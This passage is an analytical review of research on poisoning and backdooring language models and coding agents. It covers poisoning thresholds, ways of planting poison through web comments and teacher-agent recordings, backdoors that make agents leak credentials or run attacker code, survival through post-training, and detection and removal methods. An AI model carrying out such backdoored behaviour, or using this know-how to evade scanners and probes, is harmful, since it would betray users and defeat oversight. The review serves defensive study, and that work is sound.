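Later studies have mostly confirmed that the number of poisoned examples matters, but they have found quite different thresholds. *SilentCall* reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model that varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. No backdoor formed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, or even with 750 when they made up 49% of the data. Backdoors became common at about 1,000. Near that threshold, chance had a large effect, and four runs that differed only in their random seed had attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

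*SilentCall* concludes that a larger clean dataset gives no protection against a fixed number of poisoned examples. Its clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples, so that conclusion relies heavily on the wider range tested by Souly and colleagues. In the *SilentCall* experiment, the number of poisoned examples determined whether the model learned the behaviour. The study's new finding is that their percentage determined whether the behaviour stayed hidden. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model usually learned the behaviour but also showed it without the trigger. Of the backdoored models with at least as much clean data as poison, 31 of 36 misbehaved on no more than 2% of ordinary prompts. Only 7 of the 27 with more poison than clean data stayed within that limit.

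Dilution can also matter when an attacker has barely enough poisoned examples. In further tests of their number lists, Clarke and colleagues found that with 500 poisoned examples, too much clean data weakened the backdoor. With 1,500, the highest attack success rate in each run stayed between 42% and 62%, even after they added 400,000 clean examples. The minimum number of poisoned examples also seemed to depend on batch size, which fits the idea that a model needs enough separate training steps on poisoned data.

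Percentages probably remain the better guide to damage that needs no trigger. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much random poison worsens a model's predictions of ordinary text. The relative rise in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the poisoning rate by tokens, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Halder and colleagues proved that a should be 2 under standard smoothness assumptions, so halving the rate would cut the damage to a quarter. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, which they explained by the large influence of rare examples in the data. The amount of poison rose with the rate in these comparisons, so they do not show whether the amount or the rate matters. But without a trigger, clean and poisoned text affect the same predictions, so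 more clean text should reduce the damage. The percentage also mattered most in *Phantom Transfer*.

### Getting 250 documents into the data

The 250 documents in the study were already in the training set. An attacker on the web would have to publish many more, because most would never reach a training set. In The Independent, Mavroudis and Hicks of the Alan Turing Institute suggested that it would be relatively easy to create 250 poisoned Wikipedia articles. Creating them might be easy, but the documents in the experiment contained long stretches of gibberish, which Wikipedia's editors would delete as soon as they saw it. The attacker would have to time the edits so that a snapshot of the site captured them before editors removed them, as Carlini and colleagues described.

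Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much poisoned text would reach the training data through a different route, comments under web articles. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl, then simulated planting comments without posting anything on real sites. About 72% of the comments survived when software converted the pages to plain text, and 5.5% of the pages with surviving comments passed an open dataset's filters. Multiplying these rates (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) gives about a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds. An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the data. Graf and colleagues gave a range of 100,000 to one million.

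They considered this feasible with automated posting, but their comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. There is no evidence that 250 pages with one short comment each would have the same effect. Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the gibberish poison but left about two-thirds of planted false claims intact.

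The team also pretrained models on data that included comments favouring one company over a rival. The models ranged from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with training data in proportion, and 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned at every size. The bias rose from 3.0 percentage points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. This would be expected if the number of poisoned tokens matters, since the largest model saw 20 times as many as the smallest, but the difference in model size could also explain it. Fine-tuning on clean data then cut the largest model's bias to 2.3 points.

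### The case for publishing

Souly and colleagues recognised that their paper might encourage attackers. They pointed out that the attacks were already public, and they released no code or data. The paper describes the gibberish attack in some detail, so withholding the code offers limited protection.

Anthropic argued that poisoning is "somewhat defense-favored", because attackers must commit to their poison before defenders inspect the data and the finished model. It also argued that attackers gain little from knowing how many documents they need, since their main difficulty is getting any into the training data. This second argument is weaker, because the number of documents determines how much access attackers need. At the success rate Graf and colleagues estimated, placing 250 documents would take about 190,000 attempts. If poisoning required a fixed percentage of the training data,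 the largest model would need 5,400 documents, and placing them would take more than four million attempts.

Knowing the number also helps defenders judge their filters. If 25,000 poisoned documents reach a filter that catches 99% of them, 250 will still get into the training data, which may be enough for the attack to work. If the attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of the training data instead, the same filter would make an attack on a large model hopeless for almost anyone.

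## 2024 to 2026: backdoors in coding models and agents

A backdoor in a model that writes or runs code can do harm before anyone notices, whereas the 250-document backdoor made a model write gibberish, which a user would notice at once. For example, a programmer may accept an insecure suggestion and release it in a product. The security hole then remains even if the programmer stops using the model.

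An agent can do harm more directly because it acts on its own output. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, warns that a backdoor can affect how an agent plans, which tools and commands it uses and what it stores in memory, and can make it leak data. An attacker can also deliver a trigger to an agent more easily, by putting it in the web pages, files or messages from strangers that the agent reads, whereas a chatbot mostly reads what its user types.

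Scanning a model's file doesn't reveal such a backdoor. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) argues that nobody can tell a backdoor in the weights apart from any other ability until the trigger appears.

### Insecure code that scanners miss

Early work focused on code-completion models, which suggest the next lines as a programmer types. At the USENIX Security conference in 2024, Yan, Wang and colleagues presented CodeBreaker, an attack that makes such a model suggest code with disguised security holes. They poisoned about 0.2% of the files in a fine-tuning dataset. The model then suggested insecure code when a trigger was present, and the disguise kept conventional vulnerability scanners and GPT-4 from detecting the holes.

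Many companies rely on scanners to catch the mistakes coding models make. CodeBreaker suggests that scanners protect less well against deliberate attacks, because an attacker can test the poisoned code against the same scanners beforehand. A scanner the attacker had not tried might still catch it.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive subjects

In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive. Without such a mention, the model wrote vulnerable code in 19% of tests. The rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The model also refused about 45% of requests for code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. CrowdStrike tested the downloadable model, so filters on DeepSeek's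 website did not cause these results.

This resembles a backdoor in that an irrelevant detail in the prompt makes the code less safe, but it would be a very unreliable one. The increase of 8.2 percentage points means that mentioning Tibet made, on balance, about one in ten otherwise secure answers insecure. A saboteur targeting Tibetan infrastructure could have achieved a much higher success rate with published methods, and would have been unlikely to draw attention to the subject by making the model refuse related requests. A saboteur might accept a low success rate to make the flaws look accidental, but there is no evidence of that here.

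CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested that training the model to follow the Chinese government's line had taught it negative associations with certain subjects, and that these associations affected the code it wrote. The experiments on emergent misalignment make this more plausible because they show that narrow training can change a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks and that triggers can form without anyone choosing them.

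A side effect of training is therefore the better explanation, although nobody has confirmed it and the cause makes little difference to a user whose code is insecure. Only DeepSeek could easily test this explanation directly, by comparing the model with a copy that had not gone through the political part of its training.

### Three ways into an agent's training

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, examined how an attacker could plant a backdoor in an agent through its training. The target behaviour was to send the user's private information, or a description of the user's task, to an outside server. They considered three points of entry:

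- The attacker supplies poisoned fine-tuning data, in this case recordings of agents at work.
- The attacker publishes a model that already has a backdoor, and a developer fine-tunes it on clean data.
- The attacker plants instructions in a website or tool that an agent uses while a developer is recording it for training data.

They tested each on two benchmarks. In τ-Bench, an agent uses software tools to help customers of a shop or an airline. In WebArena, it carries out tasks on websites. The table shows the results of adding poisoned examples directly to the fine-tuning data.

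| Benchmark | Approximate size of clean dataset | Poisoned examples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench | 4,000 | 40 (1%) | 0% |
| τ-Bench | 4,000 | 80 (2%) | 1.0% |
| τ-Bench | 4,000 | 100 (2.5%) | 97.1% |
| WebArena | 45,000 | 225 (0.5%) | Just above zero |
| WebArena | 45,000 | 454 (1%) | 99.1% |

On τ-Bench, adding 20 poisoned examples took the attack from almost never working to almost always working. The exact threshold probably means less than it seems to, because *SilentCall* found that chance has a large effect on results near a threshold. The WebArena attack needed more poisoned examples than the τ-Bench attack, but they made up a smaller percentage of the data. The amount of clean data for each benchmark stayed the same, so these results can't show whether the number or the percentage of poisoned examples matters more.

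The attack worked more often on larger models than on the smallest one. With 5% of the τ-Bench data poisoned, it succeeded in 47% of tests on a 3-billion-parameter model and in more than 99% on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

Success also depended on the type of trigger. On WebArena, at a poisoning rate of 5%, a trigger in ordinary language worked in 98.2% of tests, while a random-looking one of similar length worked in 8.4%. *PoisonBench* had found that an everyday question was a weaker trigger than odd phrases, so neither ordinary nor unusual wording always works better.

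### When an agent collects poisoned data itself

The third point of entry is the recordings of one agent's work that are used to train another model. Paying people to demonstrate tasks is expensive, so developers often have a capable agent, the teacher, attempt many tasks and then fine-tune a cheaper model, the student, on recordings of the teacher's work. If the teacher follows malicious instructions on a web page, the recording becomes a poisoned training example. A prompt injection normally affects one session, but here it has a lasting effect on the student, and the attacker never needs access to the dataset.

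In the simulation, poisoned recordings made up 5% of the τ-Bench data and 2.3% of the WebArena data. After fine-tuning, the student obeyed the planted instructions in 100% of tests on τ-Bench and about 92% on WebArena. Before fine-tuning, it had obeyed the same text in only 17% of tests on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena. Boisvert and colleagues use this comparison to answer the objection that the attack is just prompt injection, since the text of the planted instructions was itself the trigger.

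That comparison probably overstates the effect of the poison. Fine-tuning also taught the student to use its tools, a skill it needs to carry out a malicious instruction. On WebArena, the student completed 0.6% of ordinary tasks before fine-tuning and 16.3% afterwards. A student fine-tuned on clean recordings would have been a fairer comparison.

The simulation also gave the attacker a lot of influence over what the teacher saw. In the τ-Bench version, the attacker controlled one of the agent's tools. Someone who owned a few web pages would have much less influence over a teacher that browsed the whole web. That might still be enough for the attack to work if the developer collected data from a small set of sites.

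### What a developer would have seen

The backdoors barely affected ordinary work. When the researchers poisoned the fine-tuning data directly, the agents completed about as many tasks as agents fine-tuned on clean data. A developer would therefore see a clear improvement over the old agent and have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

None of four models designed to flag harmful content caught more than 8% of the directly poisoned examples on either benchmark. The one that caught the most also flagged 52% of the harmless τ-Bench examples, apparently because they contained the addresses and credit card numbers usually found in customer service records.

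One of the four did much better on the recordings from WebArena, which contained the text of the malicious instructions. It caught 69.3% of the poisoned examples without a false alarm, but would still have left about 380 of the 1,242 poisoned examples in the data. Boisvert and colleagues considered this more than enough to compromise a model, though their evidence does not fully support this. In their direct-poisoning experiment, 225 examples had only just begun to have an effect, and they did not test any number between 225 and 454.

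A method that looks for unusual patterns in a model's internal activity detected every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless tasks on τ-Bench and 100% on WebArena. Using another language model to judge each action produced mixed results. GPT-5 mini detected every attack on WebArena with no false alarms, but on τ-Bench it detected none and flagged 89% of harmless actions. Sending customer data to an outside service can be a normal part of customer support, so a judge needs the user's request and the agent's earlier actions as context.

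### From web text to an agent's actions

Boisvert and colleagues assumed that the attacker could reach the fine-tuning stage, directly or through a teacher model. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, published in October 2026, Hu and colleagues tested whether an outsider who can only put text on the web could also plant a backdoor in an agent. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned. They then used only clean data to train the models as agents that operate a computer through typed commands.

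The target behaviour was to download and run a program from the attacker's server. This is more dangerous than a fixed action because the attacker can later replace the program without modifying the model again.

The study compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path that contains a particular company's name. Such paths already exist on that company's computers, so the attacker would not have to deliver the trigger. The backdoor also worked with paths that had not appeared in the poisoned documents.

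Poisoned documents worked best when written as ordinary technical prose. Documents that imitated conversations with an assistant, as in the study by Zhang and colleagues, were much less effective. Technical prose is also harder for a developer to filter out than text that looks like a chat log, because technical documents are a normal and valuable part of the training data.

### One success in 32 tries

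The paper's main result is an attack success rate of about 92% for the largest model. The researchers ran every test prompt 32 times on each model and counted it as a success if the target behaviour appeared at least once. The appendix also gives the rate for a single try. The table shows both rates after all post-training, averaged over three training runs.

| Parameters | File path: at least once in 32 tries | File path: single try | Rare string: at least once in 32 tries | Rare string: single try |
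|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The single-try rate is the appropriate comparison with results from most other studies. The best attack succeeded on about half of single tries, which is still a serious failure for software that can run programs.

Hu and colleagues defended their rule on the grounds that an agent in wide use would meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. If every try has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 tries is:

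1 − (1 − p)^32

With p at 2%, this comes to about 48%, so the argument is reasonable in principle. But the backdoor worked repeatedly on a minority of prompts and hardly ever on the rest. In one run with the rare string, it worked in 4.0% of single tries. The formula would predict success on about 73% of prompts at that rate, but the actual figure was 20%. An attacker would therefore gain more from trying many different prompts than from repeating the same one.

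The researchers counted an attack as successful if the model wrote the malicious command, but they did not run the commands. Another model checked a sample and judged that nearly all would have worked. Users would still have some protection if their agent asked for permission before running a downloaded program or had no internet access.

The 92.7% was also measured on favourable requests. In tests of the file path trigger, users asked for help setting up software, and at least one explicitly asked the agent to use a remote setup script. Downloading and running a program is a natural response to such a request, so the backdoor mainly had to supply the attacker's address. The rare string was tested on unrelated tasks, and the researchers had removed any that involved downloading or installing something. Some of the gap between the two triggers may therefore be due to the requests.

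The tests also leave some doubt about how precise the file path trigger is. The poisoned models never showed the target behaviour on a standard set of 300 ordinary requests. The researchers tested the rare string more strictly by repeating its prompts with the string removed or replaced, and the behaviour appeared in at most 0.06% of answers. They describe no similar test for the file path, such as the same setup requests with another company's name, so it is unclear whether the model responds only to the name or partly to requests for remote setup.

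### Far more than 250 documents

These results show that an outsider's text could, in principle, cause a finished agent to take a harmful action, but that this requires much more poisoned text than making a model output gibberish. A poisoning rate of 0.1% meant about 100 million tokens, or about half a million documents at the average of 200 tokens per document implied by the paper's figures.

The attack nearly disappeared when the researchers retrained the largest model with the rare-string trigger and less poison, 2,500 documents or 0.0005% of the tokens. After post-training, the agent showed the target behaviour in 0.07% of single tries, about one in 1,400, and at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of the prompts. With 20 times as many poisoned documents, it did so on only 0.8% of prompts. This difference is probably due to chance, since more poison should not weaken the attack and the researchers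 trained only one model at each of these poisoning rates.

The 1.4% is still probably a real effect, since the same model never showed the behaviour without the trigger. But it was the highest of four results with 2,500 documents. The other three, from smaller models with one trigger or the other, were 0.1%, 0% and 0%.

All five attempts with 250 documents failed, but they are not closely comparable to the result of Souly and colleagues, whose 250 documents were much longer and contained 420,000 tokens, compared with about 50,000 here. The run with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, is a closer match. It produced a harmful action about once in 1,400 tries, whereas a similar amount of text reliably produced gibberish in the study by Souly and colleagues. That study did not include full post-training, as this one did, so the difference is not entirely due to the harmful action being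 harder to instil.

In the same appendix, with 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare-string trigger, the attack succeeded on 20.8% of prompts for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and only 0.8% for the 4-billion-parameter model. The smaller model had trained on 40 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, so the poison made up a larger share of its data. This result would be expected if the percentage of poisoned data affected success, and it doesn't fit the paper's claim that attacks become more successful with model size in every configuration. One run per model can't settle either question, but the results are a reason not to assume that the near-constant count applies to agents.

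The effect of model size is much clearer at the 0.1% rate, where every model was trained on the same amount of poisoned data. With the file path trigger, the lowest result among the three largest models was 88%, above the middle-sized models' highest result of 84%. Hu and colleagues expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, although the largest commercial model is far bigger than any they trained.

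### Do agent backdoors survive post-training?

In the Hu experiment, post-training hardly weakened the backdoor once it had appeared. With the file path trigger, the attack's success rate on the largest model under the 32-try rule was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after training on preference data and 92.7% after reinforcement learning on computer tasks. The rate was lower before post-training because the model had not yet learned to answer in the format of an agent, which it needed to do to carry out the attack.

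Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a backdoor in three open coding models, so that a trigger in a piece of code made the agent send secret credentials to an attacker. They then trained each model with supervised fine-tuning on clean programming tasks, followed by reinforcement learning that rewarded it for fixing bugs. Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning left the rest almost unchanged.

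The table compares the studies by single attempts.

| Study and model | Where the backdoor came from | After clean supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boisvert and colleagues, τ-Bench | Fine-tuning, 50% poisoned | Above 90% | Little change |
| Boisvert and colleagues, WebArena | Fine-tuning, 25% poisoned | 100% | Little change |
| Zhan and colleagues, 3 billion parameters | Fine-tuning | 8% | 7% |
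| Zhan and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | Fine-tuning | 20% | 20% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 30 billion parameters | Fine-tuning | 7% | 8% |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters, file path | Pretraining | 48.7% | 50.9% |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters, rare string | Pretraining | 2.2% | 1.8% |

The reinforcement learning entries in the first two rows come from Zhan and colleagues' summary of the earlier results. Their own backdoored models all started with a success rate of 100%.

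The most consistent finding is that reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks does not remove a backdoor. This fits the argument about *Sleeper Agents* that the backdoored behavior doesn't appear without the trigger, so training without it can't correct that behavior. But the trigger is also missing from clean supervised fine-tuning, which had a large effect in one study and little in another. Training length may explain part of the difference between the two stages, since Zhan and colleagues' models went through 3,000 updates of supervised fine-tuning and only 150 steps of reinforcement learning.

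It is less clear why the backdoors in *Malice in Agentland* were so much more persistent. This may be because clean data about other tasks disturbs a backdoor less, and most of the clean data for τ-Bench consisted of general examples of tool use. But on WebArena the researchers used a clean version of the same dataset they had poisoned, and the backdoor survived in every test. The studies also used different triggers, target behaviours and amounts of poison, any of which could have affected persistence.

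Zhan and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor. In one test, the backdoor's success rate in the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12%. That is a difference of six cases out of 100, which could easily be chance, and the researchers said they had not established whether it was reproducible.

An attacker can also prepare a model so that its backdoor is more likely to survive later training. With this preparation, the backdoor's success rate in the 7-billion-parameter model was 74% after supervised fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning, up from 20%. Evaluations of ordinary backdoors may therefore underestimate what a skilled attacker could achieve.

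The attack was better hidden in some models than in others. The original 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7% of a standard set of programming problems, but the version with the backdoor solved only 6.7%, and further training did not restore its ability. A developer who compared the two would probably have rejected the backdoored version. The 7-billion-parameter model solved none of the problems even before the attack, so its score could not fall.

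Some agent backdoors survive post-training, including one planted through pretraining data alone. However, commercial agents go through much longer and more varied post-training than any of these experiments used. Even a low success rate after training can matter. If an agent has a 2% chance of leaking a password each time it encounters the trigger, it is more likely than not to have leaked it after 35 independent encounters.

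### Microsoft's warning and the $100 backdoor

By 2026, security companies were treating these attacks as a practical concern. In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft report from 12 November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can make coding agents run an attacker's code. These two routes correspond to the first two points of entry in *Malice in Agentland*.

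Two days earlier, Microsoft had published *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), a report on a different attack. Researchers turned a capable agent into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten of its neurons, the small units that make up a model. Like PoisonGPT, this attack involves no poisoned data, so a developer could inspect every training example and find nothing wrong.

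An individual can also afford to plant a backdoor. *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that a researcher poisoned an open model in July 2026 in about an hour for less than $100. The researcher was Katie Paxton-Fear, whom TechNews describes as a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and a security advocate at Semgrep, which sells tools for finding flaws in code. *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle* warns that attackers could use such backdoors to run code on other people's computers or steal confidential data.

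The price is believable, since fine-tuning a small open model is cheap and Bowen and colleagues reported in 2024 that one person could devise and carry out an attack in a day. TechNews also claimed in its headline that larger models are more dangerous, but a demonstration on one model can't show whether danger increases with size. Hu's and Boisvert's experiments are better evidence for that claim, but they cover only models of up to 4 billion and 32 billion parameters respectively.

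The $100 also doesn't cover getting developers to use the model. An attacker would have to persuade them to choose it over the original, which they can download free from a source they already trust. The fake Privacy Filter shows that this is possible, but a backdoored coding model must also work well enough that people keep using it.

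## 2024 to 2026: finding and removing backdoors

The defences available against a backdoor depend on what the defender can access. The company that trained the model has both its weights and its training data, someone who downloads it has the weights but not the data, and a customer who uses it over the internet sees only its answers. Many published methods also assume that the defender has a clean copy of the model for comparison or already knows the trigger.

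### Before and during training

Filtering out poison requires access to the training data, so it doesn't help anyone who receives only a finished model. It also requires some idea of what the poison looks like. Quality filters and duplicate removal can miss fluent falsehoods, and would miss the number lists that carried hidden traits between models.

One method published in October 2026 lets the model learn the backdoor but confines it to a part that can be switched off. According to the Russian security news site SecurityLab (2026), the researchers added several specialised blocks to a model and steered the malicious behaviour into one of them during training. They could then switch that block off by setting one parameter to zero. In most tests, attack success fell from about 100% to between 0% and 10%, with little change in ordinary answers. The tests covered four model families, three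 attacks and two kinds of task. To use this method, a developer has to control the training but doesn't need to find the trigger.

### A competition to find triggers

Finding a backdoor in a finished model is harder, because the weights are not labelled. In *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) described a public contest that tested how well people could do it. They trained five Llama 2 chatbots of 7 billion parameters on poisoned preference data, using the attack by Rando and Tramèr. Each chatbot had a different secret trigger that made it comply with harmful requests.

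For each model, entrants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that, when added to any question, made the answers as harmful as possible. A reward model gave more harmful answers lower scores, and an entry's total was the sum of its average scores on the five models. The table shows the three best of the 12 entries. The last column shows how far each entry moved from the score with no trigger toward the score with the real triggers.

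| Entry | Total score | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 12.0 | 0% |
| Cod | −20.4 | 65% |
| Krystof Mitka | −29.7 | 84% |
| TML | −33.4 | 91% |
| Real triggers | −37.7 | 100% |

Mitka found one trigger exactly and all but the last character of another. The five weakest entries covered less than a quarter of the distance.

Llama 2 has about 32,000 tokens, which can form more than 10<sup>22</sup> different strings of five, too many to try. The two best entries narrowed the search by comparing the five models with one another. A model represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding, and training changes the embeddings of tokens that appear unusually often. The models had started from the same base, so the tokens whose embeddings differed most between them were likely to belong to a trigger. This left TML with between 33 and 62 candidate tokens for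 four of the models, and 480 for the fifth.

The organisers acknowledged that a real defender is unlikely to have four sister models with different backdoors. Cod managed without comparing the models, by repeatedly altering and recombining its most promising strings, but it made no progress on the fifth model. Its method also relied on sample harmful answers from a poisoned model that Rando and Tramèr had released.

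The contest was easier than real detection in other ways too. Entrants knew that every model had a backdoor and what it did, and the organisers hinted that some triggers were readable English. The organisers also poisoned 25% of the data to make the backdoors strong, five times the lowest rate at which Rando and Tramèr's backdoor appeared in a chatbot.

TML's string for the fourth model produced more harmful answers than the real trigger did, although the two shared no tokens. Researchers can also find strings that defeat the safety training of models without backdoors, so a string that makes a model misbehave is weak evidence that somebody planted one.

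### Comparing a model with its base

Assuming that the defender has the original model is more realistic, because many downloadable models are fine-tuned versions of a well-known open one. In those cases, anyone can subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and study the difference.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that this difference can reveal the trigger. A recovered trigger is more useful than a suspicion score because the defender can type it in and check how the model responds. But the backdoor did not depend on the weights that revealed the trigger. When the researchers reset all the weights they had scanned to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time.

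*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that a jailbreak backdoor switches off the model's refusals rather than promoting a topic or a fixed phrase. A defender who searches for planted content in the difference between the original and fine-tuned models may therefore find none.

### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that needs no clean copy of the model and no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026, *The Trigger in the Haystack*). It relies on two observations about backdoored models. They tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so methods for extracting training data can make them leak parts of those examples, sometimes including the trigger. Their internal activity is also unusual when the trigger is present, which the scanner uses to test the leaked fragments.

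The Hacker News (2026) described two of these oddities. Attention is the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. A backdoored model attends to the trigger's tokens in isolation from the rest of the prompt. Its output also becomes much less random, which makes sense for a backdoor with one fixed response.

Promptfoo's *LLM Backdoor Trigger Reconstruction*, an entry in a catalogue of AI security research, lists two models from Microsoft's own Phi-4 series among those tested. AI News reported that the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It recovered working triggers for most of the backdoors that made a model write insecure code. It also did better than two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, though ICLScan requires the target behaviour to be specified in advance.

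The lower success on insecure code is a significant weakness because insecure code is the more realistic threat. Such code can take many forms, so the drop in randomness should be a weaker sign.

The scanner requires the model's weights, so only developers can use it on most commercial chatbots. It is also designed for fixed triggers. A trigger that depends on context, such as news of events after the model's training, has no single string to recover. If somebody had planted the backdoor by editing weights, the scanner's first step would have nothing to extract, because the model would never have seen a poisoned example.

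Variations on a trigger sometimes activate the backdoor too. This helps defenders, because a nearly correct guess may expose the behaviour, but it makes it harder to say what counts as finding the trigger.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers that depend on meaning, such as a statement that it is a certain year. They assumed that the defender knows what the backdoor does and wants to find out when it activates. Their method searches for a change in the model's internal activity that produces the harmful action without the trigger, then checks which known concepts that change resembles. It worked on simple backdoors built to test it but failed in more realistic settings.

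### Why rare false alarms still matter

Most models on a public site are presumably clean, so even a scanner that is rarely wrong about any one model could produce mostly false alarms. In a hypothetical example, a site scans 50,000 models, 10 of which have backdoors, and the scanner detects 90% of those 10. The table shows how the result depends on the false alarm rate, which is the share of clean models wrongly flagged.

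| False alarm rate | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Chance that a flagged model has a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 5 | 64% |

The general formula is:

chance that a flagged model has a backdoor = db / (db + f(1 − b))

Here b is the share of models that have backdoors, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. When b is tiny, f matters far more than d. Raising the detection rate in the first row from 90% to 100% would find one more backdoor, but the site would still have to investigate the same 500 clean models.

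Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 models, which is encouraging, but 13 is too few to show that the false alarm rate is low enough for this. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. To be equally confident that the rate was below 0.1%, the researchers would have to test about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm.

A scanner that recovers triggers has an advantage here, because someone can check each alarm by trying the suggested trigger. If the scanner gave only a score, the site would have to find another way to investigate 500 models, or remove them all and anger their owners.

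### Watching a model at work

A defender who can't find a backdoor in advance may still detect it when it activates. Checking the model's answers doesn't require access to its weights or training data, but it does require a way to recognise bad answers, such as the database of medical relationships that Alber and colleagues used. Results for agents were uneven.

With access to the weights, a defender can also watch the model's internal activity. Anthropic did this in April 2024 with linear probes on the models from *Sleeper Agents*. At each step, a model's internal state is a long list of numbers, h<sub>1</sub> to h<sub>n</sub>. A linear probe multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

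score = w<sub>1</sub>h<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>h<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>h<sub>n</sub>

If the score is above a chosen threshold, the probe raises an alarm. Researchers usually need labelled examples of good and bad behaviour to set the weights, but a defender looking for an unknown backdoor has no examples of it. Anthropic avoided this problem by using generic pairs of statements. In one pair, the user asks whether the assistant is doing something dangerous, and the assistant answers yes in one version and no in the other. Anthropic set the weights using the difference between the model's internal states for the two answers.

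These probes could identify which prompts would make a sleeper agent misbehave, although the pairs contained nothing about the trigger or the planted behaviour. Their AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that leads to bad behaviour scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, was above 99%. The probes worked well across several base models and triggers, on models that wrote insecure code and on models that insulted the user.

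A probe's false alarm rate depends on where the defender sets the threshold, so an AUROC of 99% doesn't mean a false alarm rate of 1%. The arithmetic for scanning models applies to prompts too. If a chatbot answers a million prompts a day and a probe wrongly flags 0.1% of them, someone has to handle 1,000 false alarms a day.

The main objection is that artificial backdoors may be unusually easy to spot. Anthropic had trained its models intensively to behave one way with the trigger and another way without it, which may be why the distinction stood out so clearly inside them. Anthropic left open whether a model that became deceptive on its own would show the same sign. *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* reports that such probes do not generalize to deception that nobody intended to train.

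The objection is weaker for backdoors planted on purpose, but the probes might still miss a faint one left by a few web pages. Boisvert and colleagues tried another way of monitoring internal activity in agents, but it raised too many false alarms to be useful.

### Removing a known or partly known backdoor

A defender who finds a backdoor may want to remove it while keeping the skills the model has learned. The obvious method is to train the model further on clean data, but results have been inconsistent. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, found that fine-tuning with LoRA is notably bad at removing backdoors. They attribute this largely to LoRA's changes to the model being too weak, whereas the usual explanation was that LoRA can change a model in too few directions.

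More targeted methods require more information:

- The method in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) edits the weights directly. It needs no clean copy of the model, but the defender must already know the trigger.
- Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, repair adapters, the small files of added weights that LoRA produces and that people share online. The method compares the adapter with a base model that the defender trusts, and builds a repair in under 20 seconds. They tested it on five attacks and three models.
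- In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), the defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and then trains the model to ignore it. This can weaken the unknown backdoor too, because backdoors for the same kind of task cause similar changes inside a model. The defender therefore has to guess what kind of behaviour the attacker planted.

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) also studied whether removing one backdoor weakens others. If it does, a defender could deal with several at once instead of removing each separately.

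### The method in the November 2026 news

On 8 November 2026, SecurityLab reported that researchers had found three ways to disable backdoors before they activate, including one for backdoors whose triggers are unknown. That method appeared in March in Li and Kim (2026), *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors Without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*.

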